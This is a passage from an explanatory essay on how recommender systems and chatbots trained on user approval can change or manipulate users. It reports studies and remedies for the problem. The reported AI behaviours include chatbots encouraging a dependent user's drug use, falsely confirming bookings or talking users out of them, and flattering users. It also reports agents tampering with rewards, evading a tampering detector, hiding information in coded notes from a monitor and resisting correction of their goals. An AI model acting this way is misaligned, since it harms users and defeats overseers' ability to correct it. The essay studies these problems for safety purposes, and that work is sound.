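In 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the ranking of these clips between 1 and 5 a.m. for about a week. The boost stopped for each user once a clip had appeared in their feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, analysed data on 200,000 users, half of them from this group. The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75% and total use by 2.18%. Late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign ended.

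Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign made the system's record of users' tastes more accurate without changing those tastes. The system had been showing some users too little celebrity content to learn whether they liked it, and the campaign supplied the missing evidence. Afterwards, their feeds contained a larger share of related topics such as games and anime, and a smaller share of topics such as books and cars.

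The data fit this explanation fairly well. The topics that gained most in recommendations were those that had been associated with celebrity content before the campaign. Users also became more likely to watch what the system recommended, but this increase was spread across topics. An advertising effect should have favoured the celebrity-related ones. Viewing of live streams, which the campaign's ranking change didn't affect, stayed the same, which counts against the idea that people had simply grown fonder of the app.

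Other parts of the evidence are weaker. If the explanation is right, users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content should change the most. The estimates follow that pattern, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. Only 18% of users in the boosted group received a reminder, compared with 2% of the others. If the reminders explain the whole effect, late-night use nearly doubled after one boosted clip among the people the boost reached. Luo and colleagues did not measure tastes separately from viewing, so their data can't fully distinguish a taste the system found from one it created.

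### Feeds that change opinions

Surveys before and after a change of feed give more direct evidence that people change. In the summer of 2023, Gauthier and colleagues paid US users of X to use either its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had been using the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on policy and current events. For example, 25% of them considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. In PsyPost's *X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right*, co-author Philine Widmer said the effects were small by the usual conventions but took only seven weeks.

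Switching the algorithm off did not reverse its political effect. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm had led users to follow conservative activists, and that users kept following them afterwards. This may explain why experiments on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no political effect when researchers replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one. Those users had already spent years with the algorithm. People who had chosen the chronological feed on X may also differ from other users in ways that Gauthier and colleagues didn't measure.

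The algorithm on X did not affect how people felt about the two parties, but feeds designed by researchers can change those feelings. Across all five alternative feeds, Stray and colleagues found that the gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other shrank by 1.5 points out of 100. That would undo about two and a half years of the gap's average growth in the United States, even though the extension changed only what people saw on desktop computers. In an earlier experiment on X, moving hostile partisan posts down the feed for ten days reduced the gap by about 2 points. Moving such posts up has the opposite effect, as *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) notes in describing that method.

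### Does changing people pay?

These experiments show that feeds can change people. A system has an incentive to change people only if the change makes them engage more, and none of the experiments isolates that effect.

On X, switching to the algorithmic feed increased engagement and shifted opinions. But the feed also showed people more entertainment, and the posts it showed had nearly five times as many likes on average. People may have used X more because they enjoyed those posts, not because their opinions had changed.

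Stray and colleagues come closer to an answer because they made people less polarised and recorded how long they spent on each platform. If polarisation kept people on a platform longer, that time should have fallen. It fell by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, but rose by 0.32 on X. They conclude that we can't always assume a platform has found the feed that keeps people longest. However, the extension changed both the users and their feeds, so the change in time may be due to the posts alone.

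*Rewarding Engagement and Personalization* describes an experiment that varied the reward for engagement. Together with personalisation, that reward made audiences more polarised and led them to consume more ideologically extreme content. The experiment doesn't show that the polarisation itself increased clicks.

Even if changing users' tastes would increase engagement, a recommender can learn to do it only if its training reflects that increase. The Chinese video platform ranks each clip by the reactions it predicts to that clip, such as viewing time, likes and shares. A system that learns only from immediate reactions isn't rewarded for cultivating a taste that increases viewing next month. But the platform weights those reactions to suit its business goals, and its main measure of success is total use. If its staff keep adjusting the weights to whatever increases use over several months,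 they act as an outer loop that can reward cultivating tastes. A recommender that learns directly from long-run engagement, as reinforcement learning allows, can be rewarded for this without staff adjustments. Kasirzadeh and Evans report that large platforms, including Facebook, have begun to adopt reinforcement learning. Whether a particular feed has learned to cultivate its users' tastes therefore depends on details of its training that outsiders can rarely see.

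## Language models trained on users' approval

Chatbot developers have published more about their training than companies that run feeds have, and one developer has publicly explained how an update went wrong. Chatbots also have more freedom than feeds, which choose among existing posts. A chatbot can write whatever is most likely to please its user.

### From a reaction to a reward

Developers first train a language model to predict text, then adjust it using people's reactions to its answers. The standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), relies on comparisons. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a person, often a paid annotator, picks the better one. From many such choices, developers train a second model, the reward model, to give each answer a score $r$ that predicts which one people will pick:

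$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}} .$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another should be preferred about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model to write high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour.

A thumbs-up comes from a user and concerns a single answer. Developers can train a reward model to predict how likely an answer is to get one, or they can train the language model directly on answers marked good or bad. Either way, an error can enter at the record, the report or the person:

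| | Comparisons by annotators | Ratings by users |
|---|---|---|
| Record (the data and the reward model) | The model writes the answers that people compare, so its habits shape what the reward model learns | The same, and the data cover only the users who bother to rate |
| Report (the choice or rating) | A wrong answer can look right to someone who can't check it | An answer can flatter the user or hide a failure |
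| Person (what they believe or want) | Harder to change, because the model usually knows nothing about the annotator | The model can respond to what it knows about the user, over one conversation or many |

A user's report can lose its meaning without anyone being deceived. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of Meta's Llama model partly on the heart reactions that users leave on about one chatbot message in a thousand. They chose hearts because new users who gave more of them were more likely to be active a week later. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the version trained with the most weight on hearts received 28% more of them than the baseline.

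The model had also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often leave a heart as they finish a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one. The share of answers containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and the model sometimes repeated its farewells to a user who was still typing. Its helpfulness score fell by 16%, and its safety score also fell. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) describes how to catch such tricks by predicting several user behaviours over different periods instead of one reaction.

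Developers can also keep users' ratings out of reinforcement learning and still select for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of Meta's social chatbots. The team considered user signals noisy, so it based the main reward on annotators' comparisons and used predicted thumbs-ups only to help choose training examples. But in an outer loop like the one on the simulated news site, each round drew on conversations with earlier versions, and Meta judged new versions by how much people used them in seven-day trials.

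### Four settings with simulated users

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when feedback is *gameable*, meaning that a system can win approval by behaviour that doesn't serve the person who gives it. They built four settings:

| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
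| Therapy talk | Describes a harmful urge, such as gambling or drug use, and rates encouragement highly | To encourage the urge, sometimes with practical advice |
| Booking | Wants a flight, hotel, restaurant table or event ticket, and can't see that the booking tool has failed | To claim success, ignore the failure or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice on an action | Is unsure whether to try something harmful, and has a good experience if they do | To leave out the risks, so that the user is more likely to go ahead |
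| Politics | Asks a question that reveals their views | To agree strongly, however extreme the views |

The chatbot was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that Meta had already trained for safety. In each round it talked to simulated users for one or two turns, and another language model, playing the user, rated its answers from 1 to 10. The researchers treated the top sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-ups and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs-downs. They trained the chatbot to write more answers like those in the top group and fewer like those in the bottom, then started the next round with the updated chatbot.

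The chatbot's behaviour was almost entirely good at the start, except for some of its advice on actions. It became harmful within a few rounds, even though it could discover new behaviour only through random variation in its answers. Google's Gemma-2 models, including one more than three times as large, also became harmful.

Williams and colleagues call this "feedback gaming". They reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes to people, such as to their values. A false booking confirmation changes only the report, since the user still wants the ticket. The advice setting comes closer to changing the person, because the chatbot gains by getting someone to take up a habit they then enjoy.

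### Harm aimed at 2% of users

Realistically, not everyone in a therapy-like conversation rewards encouragement, so Williams and colleagues made most of the simulated users prefer good advice. The chatbot also saw a short profile of each user, which described the gameable ones as gullible or too dependent on it. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful urges while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

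In a run with 10% gameable users, the researchers compared the chatbot's responses to two versions of a restaurant owner who had been off methamphetamine for three days and was struggling to stay awake at work. The versions differed only in character traits. The chatbot told the dependent version to take a small hit, but suggested other ways of coping to the one willing to examine his addiction. When the researchers had it write out its reasoning first, it presented the drug as a way for him to keep his job. It nearly always justified harmful advice as good for the user in this reasoning, although the training had never involved written reasoning.

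Some invented ratings show why targeting pays. Suppose gameable users give encouragement a 9 and honest advice a 4, while everyone else gives encouragement a 2 and honest advice an 8. With 2% of users gameable, the averages are:

| Policy | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Encourage everyone | 2.14 |
| Advise everyone honestly | 7.92 |
| Encourage only gameable users | 8.02 |

Targeting barely changes the average rating, but it raises the rating by 5 points in each conversation with a gameable user. With these numbers, encouragement raises the expected rating only if the user is more than about 55% likely to be gameable, so the chatbot needs some sign that the user is.

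In further tests, half the users were gameable, and the chatbot learned to target them using different kinds of clues. When the profiles differed only in favourite colour, it learned to target users who liked red, and did so faster than it had with gullible users. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may make a safety-trained model more careful. When both groups opened with identical messages, the chatbot had to judge from the rest of the conversation. It then behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with other users.

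Paid annotators are harder to target because the chatbot usually has no information about the one who will judge it. It can therefore learn only tricks that work on annotators in general.

### Safety data and a judge

Williams and colleagues tried to prevent the harm by mixing standard safety examples into every round of training. This had little effect, even when the examples made up 75% of the data. The examples did improve the chatbot's scores on public tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), so a developer relying on those tests would have thought the remedy had worked.

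A stronger model, GPT-4o-mini, also served as a judge that removed harmful conversations before training. The versions tested used a plain question about harm, a set of written principles, a five-point scale, or the rejected conversations as examples of what not to do. Filtering often reduced harm, but no version worked best everywhere.

In the booking setting, filtering stopped the chatbot from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to talk people out of booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. This is harder to detect because a user who gives up on the trip may never find out that the booking failed. The judge's input included the failed booking, and its instructions listed hiding errors from the user as an example of deception, but it still let many of these conversations through.

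The judge did better in the therapy and political settings, where the conversations it passed were mostly harmless, but the chatbot still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline cases. A filter therefore acts as a second rater, and training favours whatever gets past the judge and pleases the user.

### From simulated users to real ones

The researchers deliberately made the simulated users gameable. The booking tool failed every time, and the harmful actions reliably led to good experiences. Llama-3-8B-Instruct also played both the chatbot and most of the users, so the chatbot may have learned some behavior that pleases a language model more than a person. The experiments therefore can't show how often real training produces manipulation, but they do show that a simple training method can find and exploit a small gameable group if one exists. They don't cover influence over long conversations,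 because training on up to ten turns was too unstable to produce more harm than training on one or two.

Williams and colleagues didn't repeat the experiment with people, partly for ethical reasons. They point to a study from the same year by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators on factual and coding questions. The goodbyes at Meta are later evidence from real users, though much less harmful than the simulated behaviour.

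Human choices favour agreement less than one might expect. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) reports that in three public collections of preference data, people chose the more agreeable answer more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. These gaps were often largest where agreeing was appropriate, such as when the user was right.

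The exceptions matter for targeting because they show that some people's approval is easier to game than others', as assumed in the simulation. When users made invalid claims about morals or relationships, the gap was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, but −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which recruits annotators in five countries to study differences in values. Preferences for agreement were also stronger in conversations where the user seemed less open to contradiction.

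Knowing about the user also makes models more agreeable. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before a question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points. A conversation with somebody else raised it too, so the models weren't only tailoring their answers to the individual. Gârbacea (2026) argues in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* that training on averaged preferences serves nobody well, and that developers can manage the risk of manipulation by limiting personalisation. Williams and colleagues expect that a separate model for each user would make targeting worse.

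### When a model writes the answers that people compare

A model can distort what developers learn even if every rater is careful and sincere, because the model writes the answers that raters choose between. *Alignment Tampering* (Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee, 2026) uses its title term for cases in which the model being trained influences the preference data and training then reinforces unwanted behaviour.

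They first trained a model, Qwen2.5-7B, to link the quality of its answers with mentioning AI, an irrelevant habit. When a prompt contained the phrase "can you", the model tended to write either a good answer that mentioned AI or a poor one that didn't. Then they applied ordinary RLHF. The model wrote four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, GPT-4.1 ranked them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers formed a pair. In 41.21% of pairs, only the preferred answer mentioned AI, while in 0.12% only the rejected answer did. When people ranked the answers, the figures were 36.05% and 1.31%.

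When two answers were otherwise similar, GPT-4.1 chose the one without "AI" 79.4% of the time. But its choices showed only which answer it preferred, not why, and the reward model trained on them preferred the answer with "AI" 76.9% of the time. After reinforcement learning, the share of answers mentioning AI had risen from 19.4% to 100%.

Hahm and colleagues repeated the procedure with nine other habits, including promoting Tesla, making sexist claims and expressing a wish to keep existing. This time, instead of using reinforcement learning, they had the model write up to 16 answers and kept the one with the highest score. All nine habits became more common.

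This learning process is riggable, because the reward function learned from the same raters depends on which answers the model writes. When answers with and without "AI" were equally good, use of the term didn't spread. Even a slight difference in quality was enough to increase its use from 11.0% to 33.2% of answers when the model picked the best of 16. The raters' wishes haven't changed and their choices are honest, so only the record of those wishes is wrong.

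The remedies they tried reduced the habit but also lowered quality. Two reward models designed to resist such errors limited the habit to 59% and 67% of answers, but the resulting models beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time. With a third reward model, the habit appeared in 100% of answers, and the resulting model beat the original more than 90% of the time. Even a reward model that penalizes the word "AI" can make it more common, because selecting good answers also selects the habit that comes with them.

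The habit can spread even if the model doesn't know it is in training and has no incentive to spread it. Hahm and colleagues created the link between habit and quality on purpose, and they leave open whether such links arise in ordinary training. Someone who wanted to plant a bias could do the same. In a further test, the habit spread about as much when only 5% of the preference pairs favoured it.

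### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company also found that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the problem worse.

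OpenAI's checks before the release didn't stop the sycophantic update. Automated tests looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. A small group of users tried the update and seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it. That trial relied partly on thumbs-up ratings, which had also helped to train the model. A model that has learned to win ratings by flattery should do well in such a trial, so the result was not an independent check.

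OpenAI described its explanation as an early assessment. The company did not publish a comparison with a version of the model trained without the new reward, so outsiders can't tell how much the ratings contributed. They also can't tell from the explanation whether the model treated some kinds of user worse than others.

An earlier post, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the model's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. That should make quick flattery less rewarding, but the recommender simulations showed that longer horizons can also reward a system for changing people. Someone who relies on a chatbot for every decision might remain satisfied with it for years. OpenAI also promised to add sycophancy tests and to block releases over behaviour problems even when trials with users look good.

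### What users approve of in real conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude from one week in December 2025. They consider a conversation disempowering if it makes someone's beliefs less accurate, their value judgements less their own, or their actions less consistent with their values. Transcripts seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for such harm. They used Claude models to classify the conversations without people reading them.

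Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations (about one in 1,300), and the other two kinds were rarer. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and under 1% of those about software. In the conversations that could distort beliefs, Claude rarely invented falsehoods and more often confirmed what users already believed, such as that they were the target of a conspiracy or had a divine mission. Users often asked for this confirmation.

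Some transcripts contained signs of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, people appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, people had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message that Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably too low, because people don't always return to the chatbot to report what happened.

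Sharma and colleagues also studied more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The share of thumbs-up ratings was above average for conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of harm, and for those in which the user had visibly adopted a false belief. It was well below average when the user had visibly acted or made a judgement against their own values, since those transcripts often included regret. People give a thumbs-down to harm they notice, but someone who has accepted a false belief may sincerely approve of the conversation that produced it.

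Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful answer. People who leave ratings may also differ from those who don't. Potential for harm became more common in the rated conversations over the year, especially from about June 2025, but Sharma and colleagues couldn't determine whether the models, the users or the kinds of people leaving ratings had changed. The ratings also don't show that Claude had learned to seek approval this way, since many users arrived with their beliefs and asked for agreement.

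To find out whether training would reward such answers, Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless behaviour. They wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and scored the answers with the reward model. Choosing the highest-scoring answers made disempowering ones neither much more nor much less common, although users' ratings suggest that users prefer them.

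## Redesigning the learner so that steering does not pay

Neither safety examples nor a judge removed the simulated chatbots' incentive to game their users' feedback. Other remedies change what a system learns from, or how training scores it, and are meant to ensure that it gains nothing by steering people. Each requires the designer to know something about people or about the system's effects on them, which is often hard to find out.

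### What people would have said

Armstrong and colleagues explain counterfactual learning with an envelope. Someone tells an agent to maximise the reward described on a note inside it, and the wording of the instruction makes all the difference:

- If the agent must use the note that someone wrote an hour ago, it can't change the note, and its learning process is uninfluenceable.
- If it must use the note that will be there in an hour, the process is highly riggable, because the agent can write the note itself.
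- If it must use the note that would have been there in an hour had nobody switched the agent on, the process is uninfluenceable again. The agent can still write a note, but doing so tells it nothing about what people would have written without it.

The last instruction works for any learning process. The designer chooses a baseline policy $\bar\pi$, which is the reference behaviour, such as staying switched off. For each environment $\mu$, the new rule is

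$$P(R \mid \mu) = \sum_h P(h \mid \bar\pi, \mu)\, P(R \mid h).$$

Applying this method means working out which reward functions the original process would learn from the histories that the baseline policy would produce in that environment. The result depends only on the environment, as the definition of an uninfluenceable process requires.

Suppose the child's parents answer independently and the baseline is to ask the mother. In BD, where she says "banker" and the father says "doctor", the right reward function is now $R_B$ whatever the child does. If the child asks the father and hears "doctor", it learns nothing about the mother's answer and remains evenly split between banker and doctor. The corrected learner in the grid simulation worked this way, and it went to the mother even though the father was nearer.

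The designer can use any baseline policy in the formula, including a bad one. If the baseline tossed a coin and asked whichever parent it picked, the right reward function in BD would be an even mix of the two reward functions. If the baseline forged the note in the envelope, the learning process would be uninfluenceable but worthless. The designer therefore has to find a policy that barely influences people but still gives them a chance to say what they want. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which the baseline policy walks to the user and waits.

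The agent also has to predict what people would say in a world that never happens. Everitt and colleagues think it can learn to do this if the causes of people's feedback are learnable and work the same way in that world as in the actual one. Unlike the Bayesian agent that Shah defended, this agent doesn't need its designer to specify how people's words relate to their wishes. Shah's agent can't learn that relationship from data because nobody observes the true reward function. Both kinds of learner can require a lot of computation.

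A counterfactual learner may ignore a real correction if people would not have made it under the baseline. Suppose a household robot burns the dinner and its owner tells it to stop cooking. If the baseline was to stand still, the robot would not have burned the dinner and the owner would not have told it to stop, so it may carry on cooking.

A process that people can modify at run time is almost certain to be riggable, so Armstrong and colleagues conclude that designers who want an uninfluenceable one must settle a great deal in advance. Even "ask a parent" requires definitions of "ask" and "parent" that the agent can apply to the world. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether some compromise could be almost unriggable and still easy to change.

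An algebraic fix can also make a learning process unriggable by correcting its averages. After each action, it takes the reward function the agent expected under the baseline, subtracts the one the agent would now expect, and adds the difference to whatever the agent learns. For example, suppose the household robot can ask its owner or flip its own switch to "cook", where a meal is worth 10 points and a tidy room 4. If the baseline is to ask, the robot expects an even mix of the two reward functions. Flipping the switch would normally give it the cooking function $R_C$ alone, but the correction changes that back to the even mix. The robot then earns only 5 for a meal, compared with an average of 7 if it asks.

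The correction can also create reward functions that nobody intended. Suppose the baseline is to flip the switch, so that the robot expects $R_C$, and let $R_T$ be the tidying function. If the robot asks instead, the correction gives it

$$\tfrac{3}{2}R_C - \tfrac{1}{2}R_T \ \text{ after "cook"}, \qquad \tfrac{1}{2}R_C + \tfrac{1}{2}R_T \ \text{ after "tidy"}.$$

These average to $R_C$, as they should. But a robot that hears "cook" now loses points if the room is tidy, and one that hears "tidy" cooks anyway, because half of 10 is more than half of 4. Unriggability also isn't enough to prevent every trick, and an agent could still act like the chess player who swaps reward functions and loses on purpose.

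### Judging plans by the current reward function

A different remedy lets people change the reward function whenever they like, but gives the agent no credit for the change. Everitt and colleagues trace it to Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could rewrite their own code in 2007. The agent imagines how each plan would turn out and scores every future step with the reward function it has now. Let $S_t$ be the state of the world at step $t$ and $R_t$ the reward function in force by then. At step $k$, the two kinds of agent maximise different sums:

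$$\text{ordinary: } \sum_{t>k} R_t(S_t) \qquad\qquad \text{current-reward: } \sum_{t>k} R_k(S_t)$$

Making $R_t$ give higher rewards raises the ordinary agent's sum but not the other agent's. The learning process is as riggable as before, since the agent's behaviour can still affect which reward function it ends up with, but the agent no longer profits directly from rigging it.

Everitt and colleagues work through an example on a grid, where an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the program starts out rewarding rocks by mistake. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the program. Two other squares let the agent switch the reward for rocks or diamonds between plus and minus 1. Their analysis predicts the following:

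| Agent | Behaviour |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Sets both rewards to plus 1 and collects everything |
| Current-reward, anticipating later changes | Leaves the rewards alone but avoids the user |
| Current-reward, ignoring later changes | Leaves the rewards alone and doesn't avoid the user |
| Counterfactual | Works out that the user would have corrected the program, and collects diamonds |

An agent that anticipates changes to its reward function can foresee that, once corrected, it would stop collecting rocks. That is a loss by its current standard, so it protects the mistaken reward function. An agent that ignores such changes plans as though its current reward function will guide all its later actions, so it has no reason to prevent a correction. The better design depends on whether the designer cares more about protecting the reward function from accidents or about letting people change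 it.

An agent that ignores changes to its goal also fails to prepare for them. It may fill the goal area with rocks and then have to clear them out, or put itself where it can't achieve its next goal. A counterfactual learner can plan for several goals it might turn out to have, which may make it more careful about side effects.

The guarantee for agents that ignore changes also depends on two assumptions. First, the reward function must affect the world only through the agent's own actions. If others could inspect it, for example, the agent might change it to convince them that it will cooperate. Second, the reward must depend on the state of the world, not on which reward function is in force. For agents that anticipate changes, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise they might alter it just to learn from the user's reaction.

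Everitt and colleagues suggest combining the approaches. An uninfluenceable learner could ignore future changes to its own learning process, so it would have no reason to stop people from replacing that process if it started to cause trouble. This partly addresses Armstrong's difficulty, because designers would not have to get everything right in advance.

### A frozen model of the user

For recommenders, *Agent Incentives* proposes a similar remedy. Engineers train a separate model of the user's preferences and freeze it. They then reward the recommender for the clicks this model predicts, not for the clicks its posts actually get. The recommender still tries to choose posts the user would like, but it no longer gains by changing the user's opinions.

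In the political news example, showing a strongly left-wing user seven right-wing articles and then 23 left-wing ones got about 18 clicks, compared with 12 for thirty left-wing articles, because the right-wing articles polarised the user. A frozen model keeps the user's chance of clicking on a left-wing article at 40%, so the polarising plan scores 9.9 and the all-left-wing plan still scores 12.

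The model has to predict what the original user, unaffected by earlier posts, would click. *Agent Incentives* suggests training it to predict how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own. Ordinary feed logs don't contain this data, so a company would probably have to collect it specially.

A frozen model also goes out of date. Kasirzadeh and Evans describe a user who becomes interested in politics independently of the recommender and starts clicking on the few political articles it shows. A recommender that relies on the old model would keep showing very few. Engineers could update the model from the user's recent clicks, but those clicks may also reflect changes that the recommender caused. To identify those changes, they would need to know how the user's interests would have developed without the recommender's influence, which Kasirzadeh and Evans regard as an unsolved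 problem.

They nevertheless consider this the only one of Everitt's reward-tampering remedies that might transfer to recommenders. They reject counterfactual learning, the Bayesian learner, and the current-reward agent that anticipates changes, because all three assume that the hidden quantity does not affect the state the agent observes next. In a recommender, the hidden quantity is the user's opinions, and the observed state is a record of clicks. Opinions affect clicks, so the assumption fails. Removing clicks from the record would make the assumption hold, but the system could not then learn which recommendations work.

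Another problem is that these remedies protect the reward function, which never changes in a recommender. The user needs protection instead, because the user is part of the world that the system acts on. A designer can still use counterfactual reasoning for recommenders, but has to apply it to the user's opinions rather than the reward function.

### Asking about a different action

If an agent learns from people's approval, it can gain by tampering with the approval. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) separates the action an agent takes from the action people judge. At each step, the agent uses its policy to choose an action and carries it out. It then independently chooses a second action from the same policy and asks how much people would approve of that one. It learns only from their answer.

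Suppose people rate helping at 1 and pressing a certain button at 0, but the button adds 5 to whatever rating the agent receives next. The possible ratings are:

| | Rating for "help" | Rating for "press the button" |
|---|---|---|
| The agent has just helped | 1 | 0 |
| The agent has just pressed the button | 6 | 5 |

An ordinary learner gets a rating for the action it has just taken. It gets a 1 for helping and a 5 for pressing the button, so it learns to press. With decoupled approval, the agent asks about both actions whether it has just helped or just pressed. Helping gets one point more than pressing each time, so the agent learns to help.

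The same reasoning works for policy-gradient training, which makes an action more likely in proportion to its rating. Let $k$ be the action the agent asks about, $\delta(k)$ its honest rating, $c$ the amount that tampering adds, and $\nabla \log \pi(k)$ the adjustment to the policy $\pi$ that makes $k$ more likely. The average adjustment is

$$E[(\delta(k) + c)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] = E[\delta(k)\,\nabla \log \pi(k)] + E[c]\;E[\nabla \log \pi(k)].$$

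The last term splits into two factors because the agent chooses $k$ independently of the action that caused the tampering. The second factor is always zero because the action probabilities must still add up to 1, so the tampering has no effect on average.

Uesato and colleagues tested the method in a simulated three-dimensional world where an agent collects apples. The program stored the agent's feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent could push or throw. For comparison, they trained an agent on true rewards that it could not alter.

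| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| True rewards | 6% | 14.8 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| Ordinary, with a penalty for detected tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
| Approval of the action taken | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |

The agent with true rewards had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% is presumably the rate of accidental disturbance. Decoupled approval matched that rate. Most of the improvement came from using approval, even without decoupling. An approval rating already takes an action's consequences into account, so the agent didn't have to plan ahead and no longer went looking for blocks to move. It still moved blocks when it came across them, and decoupling prevented most of this.

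The penalty for detected tampering failed. The detector had caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent it had not seen before, but an agent trained against it learned to move each block a little at a time and tampered undetected in 46% of episodes. The chatbots that learned to talk users out of booking, instead of lying about the booking, got past their judge in much the same way.

These results come from only two training runs per method, and the approval was unrealistically good. It came from a network trained on the true rewards, over roughly 100 million steps. Human approval costs far more and contains more mistakes. People would also have to rate actions the agent did not take, by imagining the results.

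The method's main assumption is that tampering raises every rating equally. Uesato and colleagues consider this too strong for many real settings, and it seems especially doubtful when the agent is altering a person's judgement. They describe "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the rating only when the question is about that same action. Suppose we replace the button with flattery, which makes a user rate flattery 5 points higher but changes no other rating. If the agent flatters the user a fraction $p$ of the time, flattery gets an average rating of $5p$, while helping still gets 1. Training then favours flattery if the agent uses it more than a fifth of the time. An agent that starts below that level would learn to stop flattering, but one that starts above it would learn to flatter more.

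Farquhar and colleagues tested a related idea on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. In their training method, MONA, an overseer rates each action the model takes but must not base the rating on what happens afterwards. One experiment involved loan applications in which the applicant's nationality affected how the loan turned out. A monitor checked the model's notes for references to nationality. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its notes using a code and use it for the decision, but under MONA it didn't. The protection could fail if the overseer's ratings did depend on outcomes.

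MONA does not prevent sycophancy, because a flattering answer can win approval immediately. It also limits a model to plans that its overseer can recognise as good, which may rule out better ones. Farquhar and colleagues therefore did not recommend it for the systems of early 2025, whose risks they considered limited. They presented it as preparation for much more capable systems.

Developers can also tell a model not to steer people, without changing its training. *CogManip* (2026) describes 4,000 conversations in which GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek-V3.2 received extra instructions. Telling the models to be objective and respect the user's autonomy tended to reduce the most harmful kinds of manipulation. Giving them goals such as making the user more dependent could shift them towards covert emotional tactics. But instructions don't change what training rewards, so a model that keeps learning from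 users' approval would still have an incentive to steer them.

### Leaving delicate states out of the score

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, developed a more general remedy that can be applied directly to a person's opinions. They call part of the world *delicate* if it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate action. Political beliefs are an example, since few people would trust a company to decide which beliefs its recommender should reward. An asset's price can be another, because the law may forbid deliberately influencing it. Leaving such things out of the reward function is not enough to protect them, because a recommender rewarded only for clicks can still get more clicks by changing people's opinions.

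A path-specific objective gives an agent credit for the effects of its action except those that pass through the delicate state. Let $U(a, z)$ be the reward for action $a$ when the delicate state is $z$, and let $Z_a$ be the delicate state that $a$ would bring about. The designer also chooses a default action $\bar a$. The two objectives are then

$$\text{ordinary: } E[U(a, Z_a)] \qquad\qquad \text{path-specific: } E[U(a, Z_{\bar a})].$$

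The agent still chooses $a$, but the score is computed as though the delicate state had followed from the default action. In the causal diagram, this removes every path from the decision to the delicate state, so the agent has no instrumental control incentive on that state.

The earlier example shows how the scoring works. The political post got 6 clicks from an agitated user and 2 from a calm one, while the apolitical post got 3 and 4 respectively. Only the political post agitates the user.

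| | Ordinary score | Path-specific, with the apolitical post as default | Path-specific, with the political post as default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political post | 6 | 2 | 6 |
| Apolitical post | 4 | 4 | 3 |

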